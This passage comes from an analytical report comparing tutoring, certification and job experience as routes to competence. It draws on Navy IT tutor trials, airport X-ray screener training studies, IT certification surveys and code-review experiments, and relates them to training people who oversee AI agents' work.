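| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troubleshooting, total points | 132 | 70 | 4.19 | 4 teams |
| Harmful changes per problem attempted | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.85 | 4 teams |
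| Unnecessary steps per problem attempted | 0.48 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 4 teams |
| Review board interview, 0 to 5 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 1.07 | 12 people |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 272 | 132 | 3.11 | 12 people |
| Network design, 0 to 5 | 3.89 | 2.73 | 0.74 or 0.33, not significant | 2 teams |
| Security, share of available points | 44% | 69% | −0.97, not significant | 4 teams |

In troubleshooting, the tutor graduates attempted 140 problems and solved 104, while the experienced sailors attempted 100 and solved 52. The tutor graduates were therefore faster and more accurate. Their advantage was at least as large on difficult problems. They solved 65% of the hard problems they attempted, compared with 33% for the sailors. They also solved three of the five very hard problems, which no other group attempted.

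The tutor graduates took fewer than half as many unnecessary steps per problem as the sailors, so they did not achieve this by trying things at random. They also did less damage, which matters because technicians cause about 20% of the fleet's reported problems while fixing something else. Severe damage followed 1.5% of the tutor graduates' attempts and 7.1% of the sailors'. The evidence on harmful changes is weaker than the effect size suggests, because the difference between these two groups was statistically significant but a test across all three groups was not.

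The review board was a 20-to-30-minute interview with three senior technicians, who could recognise the experienced sailors by their age and rank, so the marking was not blind. The knowledge test probably disadvantaged the experienced sailors, because it covered the whole field and technicians on large ships often specialise. The network design results provide almost no evidence, because each group had only two teams of six. Fletcher and Morrison also give two different effect sizes for network design, 0.74 in their summary and 0.33 in their results chapter.

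### The exercise that experience won

Every troubleshooting problem began with a complaint, but in the security exercise teams had to find the problems without one. Each team received a virtual network with planted security violations and had about four hours to find and correct as many as possible. The violations fell into seven areas, including viruses, compromised passwords and unauthorised displays. This is similar to looking for silent defects in an AI agent's work, since a network can run normally with a compromised password.

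The experienced sailors earned 69% of the available points, the classroom graduates 45% and the tutor graduates 44%. With four teams in each group, chance could explain the sailors' lead over the tutor graduates. But in a 2009 security test, a different group of experienced sailors, averaging 7.2 years' service, also outscored the class taught by human tutors, by 37 points to 24 (an effect size of 1.30). That lead was not statistically significant either, but two large leads in the same direction are less likely to be due to chance than one.

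Fletcher and Morrison blame the teaching. The security specialist's command recalled him soon after the 2009 course began, and his replacements were weaker both as tutors and as security experts. They taught much of the subject by lecture, so the developers had no expert tutoring to copy. If Fletcher and Morrison are right, the result supports expert tutoring, because the recruits did badly in the one practical exercise for which they had not received it.

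The knowledge test partly supports this explanation. *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier report on the same trial, gives the results by topic. The tutor graduates scored far higher than the experienced sailors on most topics, but 2.5 points lower on the ten security questions, which were worth 17 points in total. This suggests that they had learned less about security than about the rest of the course.

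The classroom graduates did as well as the experienced sailors on the security questions and had passed the exam for Security+, an industry certificate. Yet they did no better than the tutor graduates at finding violations, and poor teaching doesn't explain that so easily. The experienced sailors must have had some ability that the questions did not measure. They may have learned from years at sea what a healthy network looks like, much as Klein's fire commanders knew how a fire should behave. Their commands had also picked strong technicians, which may have helped.

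Better tutoring might still have closed the gap, but testing that would require giving recruits expert security tutoring and repeating the exercise. In 2012, Morrison and Fletcher called a proper security segment an obvious next step, but the 2014 report includes no retest. Until there is one, AI course designers should not assume that the troubleshooting result applies to finding faults nobody has reported. Designers who rely on lectures have more reason to worry, because lectures did not bring either group of trainees up to the sailors' level.

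### How large the advantage really was

The effect size of 4.19 for troubleshooting compares the totals of four teams with those of four others, and each total combines three people's work on dozens of problems. Much of the variation between people and problems cancels out in such totals, which makes the standard deviation small and the effect size large. The figure therefore doesn't show that almost every tutor graduate was better than almost every experienced sailor, as it would if it described individuals.

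Morrison and Fletcher analysed the same scores problem by problem and got 0.85. Fletcher and Casebeer give 0.74. Both figures are lower than 4.19 because a team's score on a single problem can easily be anything from 0 to 5. None of the three figures uses the spread among individual technicians, which would matter most to an employer. If a team's score were the average of its members' scores, the effect size for individuals would be about 4.19 / √3, or 2.4. This would still be very large, but the estimate is rough. With four teams on each side, a standard approximation gives even the 4.19 a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 6.7. The number of problems solved, 104 against 52, is a better guide to the size of the advantage.

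The 12 tutor graduates were probably not typical either. Morrison and Fletcher also gave the knowledge test to 26 other tutor graduates, and the 12 in the trial beat them by 62 points, an effect size of 1.73. Fletcher and Casebeer describe the 12 as a random draw from their classes, but a random draw would very rarely produce a gap that large. The other 26 beat the experienced sailors by 71 points, about half the lead that the 12 had. The typical graduate's advantage in troubleshooting may also have been smaller than the trial showed.

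It is also not entirely clear how good the experienced sailors were. Fletcher and Morrison describe them as the technicians whom others on their ships turned to for help, but in the 2012 report the same two researchers call them "representative" of technicians with that much service. Beating representative technicians would be less impressive but would still show that the recruits had made up for years of work.

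The choice of problems may have favoured the recruits. Every problem came from a case that technicians on board had failed to solve, so the exercise left out the everyday problems that sailors handle well. The tutor's developer also supplied some of the knowledge questions, although the evaluators and the Navy vetted them all. The exercises used the same Navy software that the tutor taught, which is reasonable for a Navy course but doesn't show how graduates would do with unfamiliar systems.

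The evaluators tested the tutor graduates within about a month of finishing their course, and did not measure how much the graduates remembered later or how well they worked at sea. Morrison and Fletcher recommended comparing them with classroom graduates again after 12 to 18 months. This comparison would be particularly useful for judging certificates, because employers rely on them long after the exam.

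The tutor would be hard to copy from what its evaluators have published. Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, finds the design details too scant to build on and complains that Fletcher's later papers repeat the 2014 text. Fletcher and Casebeer, for example, call human help "infrequent but essential" without saying how often students needed it. A version for training AI overseers would also require about two dozen people who already find AI failures reliably and can teach one-to-one. The Navy project lost one of its experts, and its recruits then did poorly in his subject.

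### Earlier and later students

Other groups of students also did well in troubleshooting. In November 2010, 20 recruits who had completed seven weeks of training with the unfinished tutor took the same test as 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course. Each person worked alone on 15 problems. The recruits averaged 26.6 points and the classroom graduates 5.7, an effect size of 1.86. Because this result is for individuals, it is the best evidence that students learned more from the tutor than in a classroom, but it does not include experienced sailors. The class taught by human tutors in 2009 did compete against experienced sailors and outscored them at troubleshooting by 121 points to 89, though the difference was not statistically significant.

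Acuitus, the company that built the tutor, later adapted it for military veterans seeking civilian IT jobs. Fletcher and Casebeer report that 97 of the first 100 finished the 18-week course, and that nearly all who looked for work found it. But these were unusually determined people. Of 2,408 veterans who registered, 837 completed a demanding application, and only about 200 of them met the entry criteria, which included a minimum test score. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have done after an ordinary course.

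Reports of their pay also conflict. Fletcher and Morrison give a median salary of $73,000 six months after graduation, and Fletcher and Casebeer give an average job offer of $65,000. *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program Graduate Survey* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) followed a slightly larger group and found an average starting salary of $54,500, which had risen to about $73,000 by a later survey. Newkirk works for Acuitus and had no reason to understate the result, so $54,500 is probably the most reliable starting figure. It suggests employers did not initially treat graduates as experts.

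### Sherlock and rare faults

An older Air Force tutor called Sherlock achieved something similar on a narrower task. Technicians used a complex test station to check electronic parts from F-15 fighters, and sometimes the station itself broke down. Sherlock gave them 34 troubleshooting problems, with hints that began as questions and became more specific if the trainee was still stuck. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes a field test at two F-15 bases, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours on the tutor. According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours of this training improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

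At 1,800 hours a year, four years is 7,200 hours, so technicians learned around 300 times as fast with Sherlock as on the job. The ratio is this high largely because they learned so little about these faults on the job, as research on expertise would predict for faults that rarely come up at work.

This doesn't show that 25 hours could replace the four years. The comparison covers only difficult faults on one kind of equipment, and technicians learn many other things in four years. The airmen in the field test were already stationed at operational bases, so they were probably not complete beginners. Parker also worked for the Air Force laboratory behind Sherlock, which makes the field test less independent than the Navy's trial.

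### Skill without a certificate

The Navy trial is good evidence for intensive, individual training, but it doesn't show that certification works. According to Morrison and Fletcher, the most successful group, the tutor graduates, had not taken any certification exams before the trial. The classroom graduates had passed exams for at least three industry certificates, including Security+. The experienced sailors all held a Navy qualification that requires Security+, and most had other certificates. The groups differed in too many other ways for the trial to show that certificates are worthless, but the tutor graduates clearly did not need them to become skilled.

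An employer hiring by knowledge exam would also have ranked the other two groups in the wrong order. The classroom graduates averaged 164 points on the knowledge test and the experienced sailors 132. But the sailors' teams fixed more faults, averaging 70 points in troubleshooting, while the graduates' teams averaged 50. The groups were small, so neither gap is certain.

Results from 2010 suggest that how well a knowledge test measures skill depends on how people were trained. Among the students who used the tutor, knowledge scores correlated with troubleshooting scores at 0.64, so those who knew more usually fixed more. Among the classroom graduates, the correlation was only 0.07. One reason may be that many of them scored zero in troubleshooting, which left few differences for any test to predict. But an employer who saw only a candidate's knowledge score could not have told whether that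 person could use what they knew.

Lepper and Newkirk write that many employers doubted whether anyone with six months of schooling could be ready for more than an entry-level job. Veterans who graduated and needed money often accepted such jobs anyway. A practical exam that employers trusted might have got them better offers sooner, but their skill would still have come from months of tutoring.

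## Airport X-ray screeners: practice, testing and years on the job

The Navy recruits did worst at finding faults that nobody had reported. Airport security screeners spend all day looking for problems of this kind. They look at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless, and decide within seconds whether each bag needs a search by hand. Real bombs and guns are very rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A screener who lets a knife through will probably never find out. A deployer who looks for a silent defect among thousands of sound invoices has much the same problem.

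Screeners also need a credential. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Security Regulations, 2012* require them to complete training and pass an evaluation of their competence. The UK has had a national test for certifying screeners since 2003, according to QinetiQ's *National X-Ray Competency Test*. Because regulators require certification, researchers have no uncertified working screeners to compare with certified ones, so most of the evidence concerns the training and the exam.

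### Combining hits and false alarms

Researchers often combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate into one measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone who flags faulty and sound items at the same rate scores zero, however many they flag.

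An evaluator who flags 15 of 20 faulty records and 8 of 80 sound ones has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.28, or about 2.0. If they flag 18 faulty records and 30 sound ones after a course, their d′ falls to 1.28 + 0.32, or 1.6, so by this measure the course has made them worse at telling faulty records from sound ones.

That conclusion would be too harsh. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told screeners to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who became more suspicious as a result, the hit rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although nothing suggests that they had become less able. One likely reason is that threats vary more in difficulty than harmless bags do, which d′ does not allow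 for. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that gives false alarms less weight:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

For X-ray images, s is about 0.5 or 0.6. With s at 0.6, the evaluator scores 1.75 before the course and 1.79 after it, so their ability to tell faulty records from sound ones has hardly changed.

### Twelve hours of practice

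In a 2007 study, 97 working screeners at a European airport practised for about eight months with a program called X-Ray Tutor. Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, describe how it works:

1. The program inserts a fictional threat into an image of a real passenger's bag, or leaves the bag harmless.
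2. The screener has 15 seconds to judge whether the bag is safe.
3. The program immediately tells them whether they were right. If there was a threat, they can see what the object looks like in reality.
4. As the screener improves, the program turns threats to more awkward angles, hides them behind other objects and uses more crowded bags.

This comes close to deliberate practice and needs no teacher. The screeners averaged about one 20-minute session a week, or around 12 hours in all. They took a test of 256 images before they started, after four months and after eight. Half the images contained a gun, knife, improvised explosive device or other prohibited item.

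Detection improved substantially, most of all for improvised explosives. These had been among the hardest threats to find, but by the end screeners detected them almost as well as guns. Michel and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more hits. Greater suspicion alone can't explain the improvement, because it would have lowered d′.

The study had no untrained control group, so the screeners might have improved through eight months of work or by taking the same test three times. The published results omit the actual scores for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many bombs a trained screener still misses. Adrian Schwaninger, one of the study's authors, also developed X-Ray Tutor. CASRA, a Zurich company he is affiliated with, supplies the program to all 89 Canadian airports, according to its *XRT4 deployed for CATSA* (2020). He is an author of most of the research on screeners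 described here.

Experiments at two mid-size European airports compared X-Ray Tutor, a training program that adapts to the user, with a conventional program that doesn't. At each airport, one group used each program for about 20 minutes a week. The groups performed equally well at the start. After three months, or little more than four hours of practice, the X-Ray Tutor group outperformed the other by an effect size of about 1.0 at both airports. At one airport, the 112 screeners in the comparison group did not improve in six months, although they were working, practising and taking the same tests. At the other, the comparison group improved slightly. An employer therefore can't assume that a course works just because it is computer-based and has practical exercises.

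The benefit also appeared in a larger study. In Canada, 5,717 screeners took a yearly test over four years and practised with X-Ray Tutor for varying amounts of time. Practice was associated with strong improvement for all four types of threat, both when researchers compared screeners with each other and when they followed the same people over time. The Canadian screening authority, which uses the program, paid for the research.

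Koller, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, compared 98 screeners who had used the program for six months with 95 who had not. Both groups had about three years on the job. The trained group found more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The effect sizes, converted from the published statistics, were roughly 1.9 for improvised explosives, 1.1 for other prohibited items, 0.9 for guns and 0.7 for knives. They report no test from before the training, so the groups may already have differed. But the order of the effect sizes makes sense, because screeners know guns and knives from ordinary life and almost never see a bomb.

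The trained screeners also took less time to decide what they were looking at, for every type of threat, but they located guns and knives no faster than the others. Practice seems to have improved their recognition more than their searching, which fits Klein's account of expertise.

All the screeners in these studies already had the job. The studies show that a few hours of well-designed practice can improve their performance more than further months of work, but they don't show that practice could entirely replace job experience for newcomers.

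### More years, more suspicion

Screeners with more years on the job scored slightly lower for detection in the comparison of trained and untrained groups. Koller and colleagues report almost no correlation between age and years on the job (−0.05), so age can hardly explain the lower scores. They nevertheless attribute the difference to age, because older screeners did worse and the link between years on the job and detection disappeared when they controlled for age.

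Screeners with more years on the job found slightly more threats (a correlation of 0.17), but they also rejected more harmless bags (0.27), so they may have become more suspicious. The study's measure of detection, like d′, falls when people flag more, so its small decline with experience need not mean that screeners had lost ability. There is still no sign that the extra years helped them tell a threat from a harmless object.

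In two experiments with 308 and 155 people aged 20 to 65, detection declined with age. More years on the job did not make up for the decline, although older adults still performed well. Koller and colleagues note that in other kinds of inspection, beginners usually do much worse than experts, but time on the job after initial training often makes little difference. Screeners may learn a great deal in their first months and then level off, as Ericsson's theory predicts.

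Experience may matter more for parts of the job that an image test leaves out. *Researchers find visual inspection experience is essential for airport security screening* (Bielby, 2024) describes a study that tracked the eye movements of 39 screeners, from beginners to experts, during real shifts at an Australian airport. The researchers concluded that problem solving was essential to the job. A test in which screeners only judge whether a bag is safe doesn't measure how well they resolve doubtful cases.

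### Choosing people by test

Some differences between screeners exist before they start work. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) studied 101 screeners whose employers had hired them partly for their scores on an object recognition test. Applicants see black-and-white X-ray images for four seconds each and look for guns and knives. Everyone knows what these look like, so the test measures how well applicants cope with crowded bags, overlapping objects and unusual angles. Hardmeier and colleagues think training can only partly improve this ability.

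After about a year on the job, these screeners took a different test, which covered many kinds of prohibited item. They did much better than 453 colleagues who had been hired without the recognition test and had 9.7 years' experience on average. The published statistics imply an effect size of about 1.6. The difference shrank but remained significant after adjustment for age and experience. However, the newer screeners were almost 14 years younger on average, and the two groups' ranges of experience barely overlapped, so the adjustment relies heavily on assumptions. Other changes in recruitment may also explain some of the advantage.

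Among 86 working screeners, detection at work correlated at 0.41 with scores on the recognition test and at 0.54 with scores on the test of prohibited items. The screeners also took a multiple-choice test on airport security rules. Their scores on it were a weak guide to whether they could spot prohibited items, correlating at only 0.26 with scores on the prohibited-items test.

### Planted threats at work

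Airports also measure detection on the job through threat image projection (TIP), which inserts stored images of fictional threats into X-rays of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. With TIP, screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would not otherwise get, and airports can measure each screener's hit rate. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

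For years, nobody knew how far to trust these rates. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The usual minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

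Reaching 0.7 took about 100 planted threats per screener while the average hit rate was below 90%. Reaching 0.8 took 214 on average across the four years. At this airport's rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect about 7,400 bags to see that many. Buser and colleagues also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of items:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

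Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and k is the new test's length divided by the original's. If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, a 20-item test (k = 0.2) has a reliability of 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32. If AI faults vary in difficulty as much as planted threats do, scores on an exam with 20 planted faults would mostly reflect luck. The exam could still show whether a course had improved a large group, because luck averages out across many people.

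Buser and colleagues compared the hit rates with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these. Screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%. TIP hit rates therefore help predict how well screeners detect real threats, but screeners did better on TIP images than in covert tests. According to Buser, about a third of TIP images look unrealistic, so screeners can sometimes notice that an image is artificial without recognizing the threat.

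Average hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the test images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners saw an average of about 345 planted threats every six months, or roughly 2,800 in four years, so repeats must have been common. As more screeners approached a perfect score, hit rates also became less useful for telling them apart. The airport had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. A screener could have raised their hit rate just by reporting more bags.

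### From bags to AI systems

AI overseers could practise in the same way, and employers could keep scoring them after they qualify. The screener results suggest that practice would help most with failures that overseers rarely see at work. Screeners missed bombs largely because they didn't know what bombs look like on an X-ray, and practice quickly fixed that. Detection of knives improved least, and Michel and colleagues suggest that this is because knives have few distinctive features and resemble harmless objects such as pens. Silent defects in an AI's work may be similarly hard to tell from correct work, so practice may help less with them.

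Practice would also take longer for AI evaluators than for screeners. A screener using X-Ray Tutor sees at least 150 bags in 20 minutes, or more than 5,000 in 12 hours. If an evaluator needs ten minutes to read each record of an agent's work, 5,000 records would take over 800 hours, or nearly half a working year. Short, carefully chosen extracts could reduce this time, but evaluators would then miss much of the practice of finding a fault in a long record.

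A bigger difference is that airports know the main kinds of threat they look for, such as guns, knives and improvised explosives. Buser points out that new threats can still change the long list of prohibited items. Training carries over only partly to unfamiliar items. In *Effectiveness of computer-based training for improving detection of Improvised Explosive Devices*, Hardmeier, Jaeger and colleagues (2010) found that the benefit depends heavily on which types of device the training includes. Under normal instructions, certified screeners tested by Sterchi and colleagues found 79% of the items they knew from training but only 58% of new ones. The 31 screeners who entered that experiment had 8.4 years' experience on average. In a second experiment, 122 certified screeners did better on unfamiliar items but still missed 30%.

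Those unfamiliar items were mostly variations on known threats, such as a combat knife with an unusual shape. A new AI model may fail in ways unlike anything its overseers have practised on.

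## How IT certifications compare with measured competence

Airport screeners cannot work without a certificate, but many IT staff can. According to *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025), 50.2% of cybersecurity job advertisements expect a professional certification. Certified and uncertified people have done the same IT jobs for decades, so it should be possible to compare their performance, but few researchers have tried. Most studies measure what users, supervisors or employers think of certified staff, or how much those staff earn.

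### Users' and supervisors' opinions

People who doubt the value of certification often cite a 2003 paper by Cegielski, Rebman and Reithel. According to its subtitle, the paper assesses the perceptions of end users, the people who use a local area network at work. They have a limited view of how well someone runs it. *Who Values Technology Certification?* (Cegielski, 2004) still cites the paper as evidence that certification does not predict a person's ability to manage a company's network.

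Users notice whether their email works and how quickly somebody fixes it when it doesn't. They usually can't tell whether the backups would restore or whether an intruder has a password. They may also blame an administrator for a slow network caused by old equipment. If users are equally happy with certified and uncertified administrators, the two groups may be equally skilled, or they may differ in ways that users don't see. The 2003 paper is therefore weak evidence that certificates fail to predict ability, and it provides almost no evidence about silent defects. Similarly, an accounts department probably wouldn't notice before the next audit that a deployer never checks the miscellaneous account, so it would be just as happy with that deployer until then.

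Opinions in favour of certification have a similar weakness. Microsoft (1998) announced that supervisors had rated its certified systems engineers as more competent than uncertified ones in nine job functions. Supervisors see more of the work than users do, but they usually know who holds a certificate, and some will have paid for it. Newly certified engineers had the same advantage as those certified for longer. This could be because preparing for the exam builds the skill, because more capable engineers are more likely to take the exam, or because supervisors were partly rating the certificate.

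The ratings came from a Southern Illinois University study. Microsoft announced it together with a study by the market research company IDC, which reported that certified staff handled 30% more help desk requests. *Measuring Your Worth* (1998), an article in the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner, noted that Microsoft had sponsored both studies and that both measured how managers and individuals perceived the benefits of certification. The article still recommended the statistics to readers who wanted their employer to pay for an exam.

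### Why recruiters value certificates

Cegielski's 2004 study instead examined who values certificates when hiring, and why, which a survey of opinions can answer. He emailed 478 pairs of HR and IT professionals at large US companies, each pair from the same company, and 92 pairs responded. The HR staff placed significantly more value on network certifications than their IT colleagues did.

Follow-up discussions suggested a reason. All 11 HR participants said that hiring a certified administrator reduced their responsibility for judging the candidate's technical competence. Several said they couldn't judge it anyway. Of the 27 IT professionals in a separate discussion, only four thought certification was related to ability, and none thought it could justify hiring someone.

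The IT professionals' scepticism is also only an opinion, and people who join an online discussion about certificates may have stronger views than most. The survey grouped all network certifications together, although some exams are much harder than others. But the HR staff's explanation shows how a certificate can be useful to an employer even if it predicts nothing, because it helps the recruiter justify the decision if the hire goes badly.

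Employers are probably most tempted to rely on a certificate when they have nobody who can assess the candidate, as is true of many organisations hiring their first AI evaluator. These employers are also the least likely to notice if the certificate is a poor guide to competence, because they lack the expertise to tell.

Anderson, Barrett and Schwager (2002), in *Information Systems Certification*, surveyed HR managers about education, experience and certification. The managers gave education and experience a weight of 40% each and certification 20%, according to Quan, Dattero and Galup (2007), in *Information Technology Wages and the Value of Certifications*.

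### Certified teams and downtime

IDC's later studies cover results that matter more to an employer, such as downtime and security incidents. A 2009 report by IDC analyst Cushing Anderson, summarised on the blog Knoxville IT Pros (2009), drew on a survey of more than 1,100 IT managers responsible for over 3,000 teams. IDC followed it with *The Value of Red Hat Certification* (2018), and Anderson later wrote *Benefits of Role-Based Certifications* (2020) and *Benefits of Certification for IT Partners and Consultants* (2021).

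| Year | Sponsor | Source of the data | Reported advantage of certified staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | None named in the blog's summary | IT managers | About 20% less unscheduled downtime; about 10% more devices in full compliance with security policies |
| 2018 | Red Hat, which certifies users of its software | Companies in several industries | 67% less unplanned downtime; new hires fully productive 38% faster |
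| 2020 | Microsoft | More than 650 IT professionals | 26% better performance overall; 37% fewer network security incidents affecting multiple devices |
| 2021 | IT Certification Council, an industry body | 602 consultants and resellers | 35% more likely to finish a project ahead of schedule |

Every named sponsor sells certifications or represents companies that do, though that doesn't make these figures wrong. The IT Certification Council's members include Microsoft, the testing company Pearson VUE, and ISACA, which issues the AI audit credential.

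More importantly, none of the studies shows that certification caused the better results. A company that can afford to send its staff on courses can probably also afford spare servers and good monitoring software. Suppose that well-funded companies have 8 hours of downtime a year and poorly funded ones have 12, whether or not their staff are certified. If the well-funded companies certify most of their staff and the others certify few, a survey will find a third less downtime at companies with more certified staff, even though the certificates make no difference.

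The 2020 study partly addresses this by comparing people with the same responsibilities. But those people may still differ in budget, employer and years of experience, and Anderson does not describe any adjustment for these. The headline figure is that certified security administrators reported 37% fewer network incidents that affected multiple devices, but they reported only 5% fewer that affected the whole system, which are the ones an employer would most want to prevent. The survey included 133 security administrators in all, so a gap of 5% could easily be due to chance.

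The 2021 study relied on what consultants reported about their own projects, including how satisfied their clients were. Anderson compared teams in which everyone held the relevant certifications with teams in which fewer than 25% did, and left out the teams in between, which makes any difference look larger. All of the fully certified teams said their project had succeeded, so this measure of success is probably too lenient to show who did good work.

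Red Hat reports that certified new hires reach full productivity 38% faster. This figure comes closest to the title question because it concerns how soon people become competent. The difference may reflect earlier experience rather than certification, because many people take a Red Hat exam after working with the company's software, and someone who already knows the software will settle in faster with or without a certificate. The infographic that reports the figure gives no sample size or explanation of how IDC measured full productivity.

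### Why higher pay does not prove skill

Pay is often used as a proxy for performance because it is easier to measure. *The Value Of Certifications*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, cites a salary gap of 11.7% between certified and uncertified IT staff. It also cites a survey in which 94% of respondents thought certified team members were worth more than their certification had cost, but neither figure measures job performance.

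Quan and colleagues made a more careful estimate from a 2004 salary survey by *Certification Magazine*, using the answers of 10,630 IT workers in the United States. They fitted an equation of this form to each type of job:

log(salary) = a + b₁ × education + b₂ × experience + b₃ × experience² + c × certificate + other factors

Education and experience are measured in years, and the certificate term is 1 for certificate holders and 0 for everyone else. The other factors include age, gender, working hours, region and company size. The squared term allows each additional year of experience to add less than the one before. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of salary, a certificate raises predicted pay by e<sup>c</sup> − 1. For the security certification CISSP, c was 0.379 among data communications staff, a premium of 46%. In the other jobs where the premium was statistically significant,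 it ranged from 14% to 30%.

For staff who run computer systems and networks, CISSP came with 27% higher pay. The same equation implies that going from five to ten years of experience raised their pay by roughly 25%, so employers apparently valued the certificate about as much as those five years.

That comparison doesn't show that the certificate can substitute for experience, because ISC2, which issues CISSP, normally requires five years of paid security work before it grants the full certification. The equation adjusts for years in IT but not for years in security, so part of the premium may reflect security experience. People who take the exam may also be more capable or ambitious, and would have earned more without it.

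Employers may also pay for the certificate itself. Quan and colleagues suggest that consultants benefit because certifications on a business card impress clients. The largest premium in their results, 73%, was for consultants with an advanced Cisco networking certification. If a certified consultant wins a contract over an equally good uncertified one, the certified consultant is worth more to their firm, but the client's network is no better off. Quan and colleagues leave open whether the value comes from the knowledge or from the credential.

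They also conclude that certifications partly substitute for experience, and that time spent preparing for one may replace some time at work. They base this on a slight fall in the estimated value of experience when they added certificates to the equation. For staff who manage local networks, for example, b₂ fell from 0.051 to 0.046. But the estimate would also fall if experienced people were more likely to hold certificates, because the first estimate would have included some of the certificates' value. To test for substitution, they would have to check whether a certificate raises pay more for someone with one year of experience than for someone with ten. Even that test would not show what employees can do, because it measures what employers pay for.

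### Experienced reviewers also miss faults

Experience isn't a reliable guide to performance either. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between them was probably how readily they flagged something. Airport screeners with more years on the job showed a similar pattern.

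Years may be the wrong measure of experience, however. In a 2018 study, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for vulnerabilities with permission. The two groups followed much the same process, but the expert bug hunters had met a wider variety of problems and so could recognise more of them. A developer who has worked on the same kind of application for ten years may have met fewer kinds of vulnerability than someone who has spent two years attacking different systems.

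This fits Klein's account of expertise and explains how experience could matter even if years of work add little. It is mildly encouraging for training, because a course can include more varied cases than most jobs do. But the evidence comes from interviews about how people work, and Votipka and colleagues did not test whether giving people more varied cases helps them find more vulnerabilities.

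A larger experiment suggests that what reviewers look for can matter more than how long they have worked. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registers users on a website. They planted two vulnerabilities in the code: it would write an error message containing users' private details to a log file if the database failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. They randomly assigned each reviewer one of four sets of instructions.

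| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the private details in the log | Found the weak password protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last percentage comes from the published count of 28 reviewers out of 41, which the paper itself gives as 61%.

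Across both vulnerabilities, reviewers without security instructions found 12% of those present, and those told only to look for security issues found 54%. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase, which is correct for the odds, but the probability rose about four and a half times. That is still a very large effect for an instruction that takes seconds to read. In another experiment they describe, 20 computer science students wrote code to store passwords, and none of them did so securely. Of another 20 explicitly asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved at least some level of security.

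Many reviewers evidently had enough knowledge to find the faults but weren't looking for them. A knowledge exam would not reveal this, because candidates can see from each question what to think about.

The effect may be partly due to reviewers becoming more suspicious. The experiment measured whether each reviewer found the planted vulnerabilities, but not how many harmless lines they also flagged. When Sterchi and colleagues told airport screeners to be stricter, hits and false alarms both rose. An improvement from 12% to 54% would probably be worth some false alarms, but an employer would want to know how many.

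The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both contained items that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For the weak password protection, the tailored checklist had an advantage of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +28. Still, reviewers with a relevant checklist in front of them missed more than half of the leaks into the log, so a course that taught people to memorise a similar list probably wouldn't help much.

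Knowledge did matter for some faults. Reviewers who had no security instructions and missed the weak password protection most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Many who missed it despite having the instructions gave the same reason. Training could help these people, since someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe will not spot the fault by paying closer attention.

Braz and colleagues also found that neither years of professional development nor experience of security incidents significantly predicted reviewers' success after adjustment for other factors. The incident result is especially relevant here but very imprecise. For the weak password protection, the published figures are consistent with incident experience halving a reviewer's odds of finding it or nearly quadrupling them. The question also covered any security incident, and dealing with a stolen laptop would not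 necessarily teach a reviewer anything about log files.

Only one of the 33 reviewers without security instructions noticed the private details going into the log. That reviewer worked at a bank that emails staff warnings about sensitive information, such as card numbers, turning up in logs. One case proves little, but it shows how people can learn from incidents they didn't witness, without taking a course or an exam.

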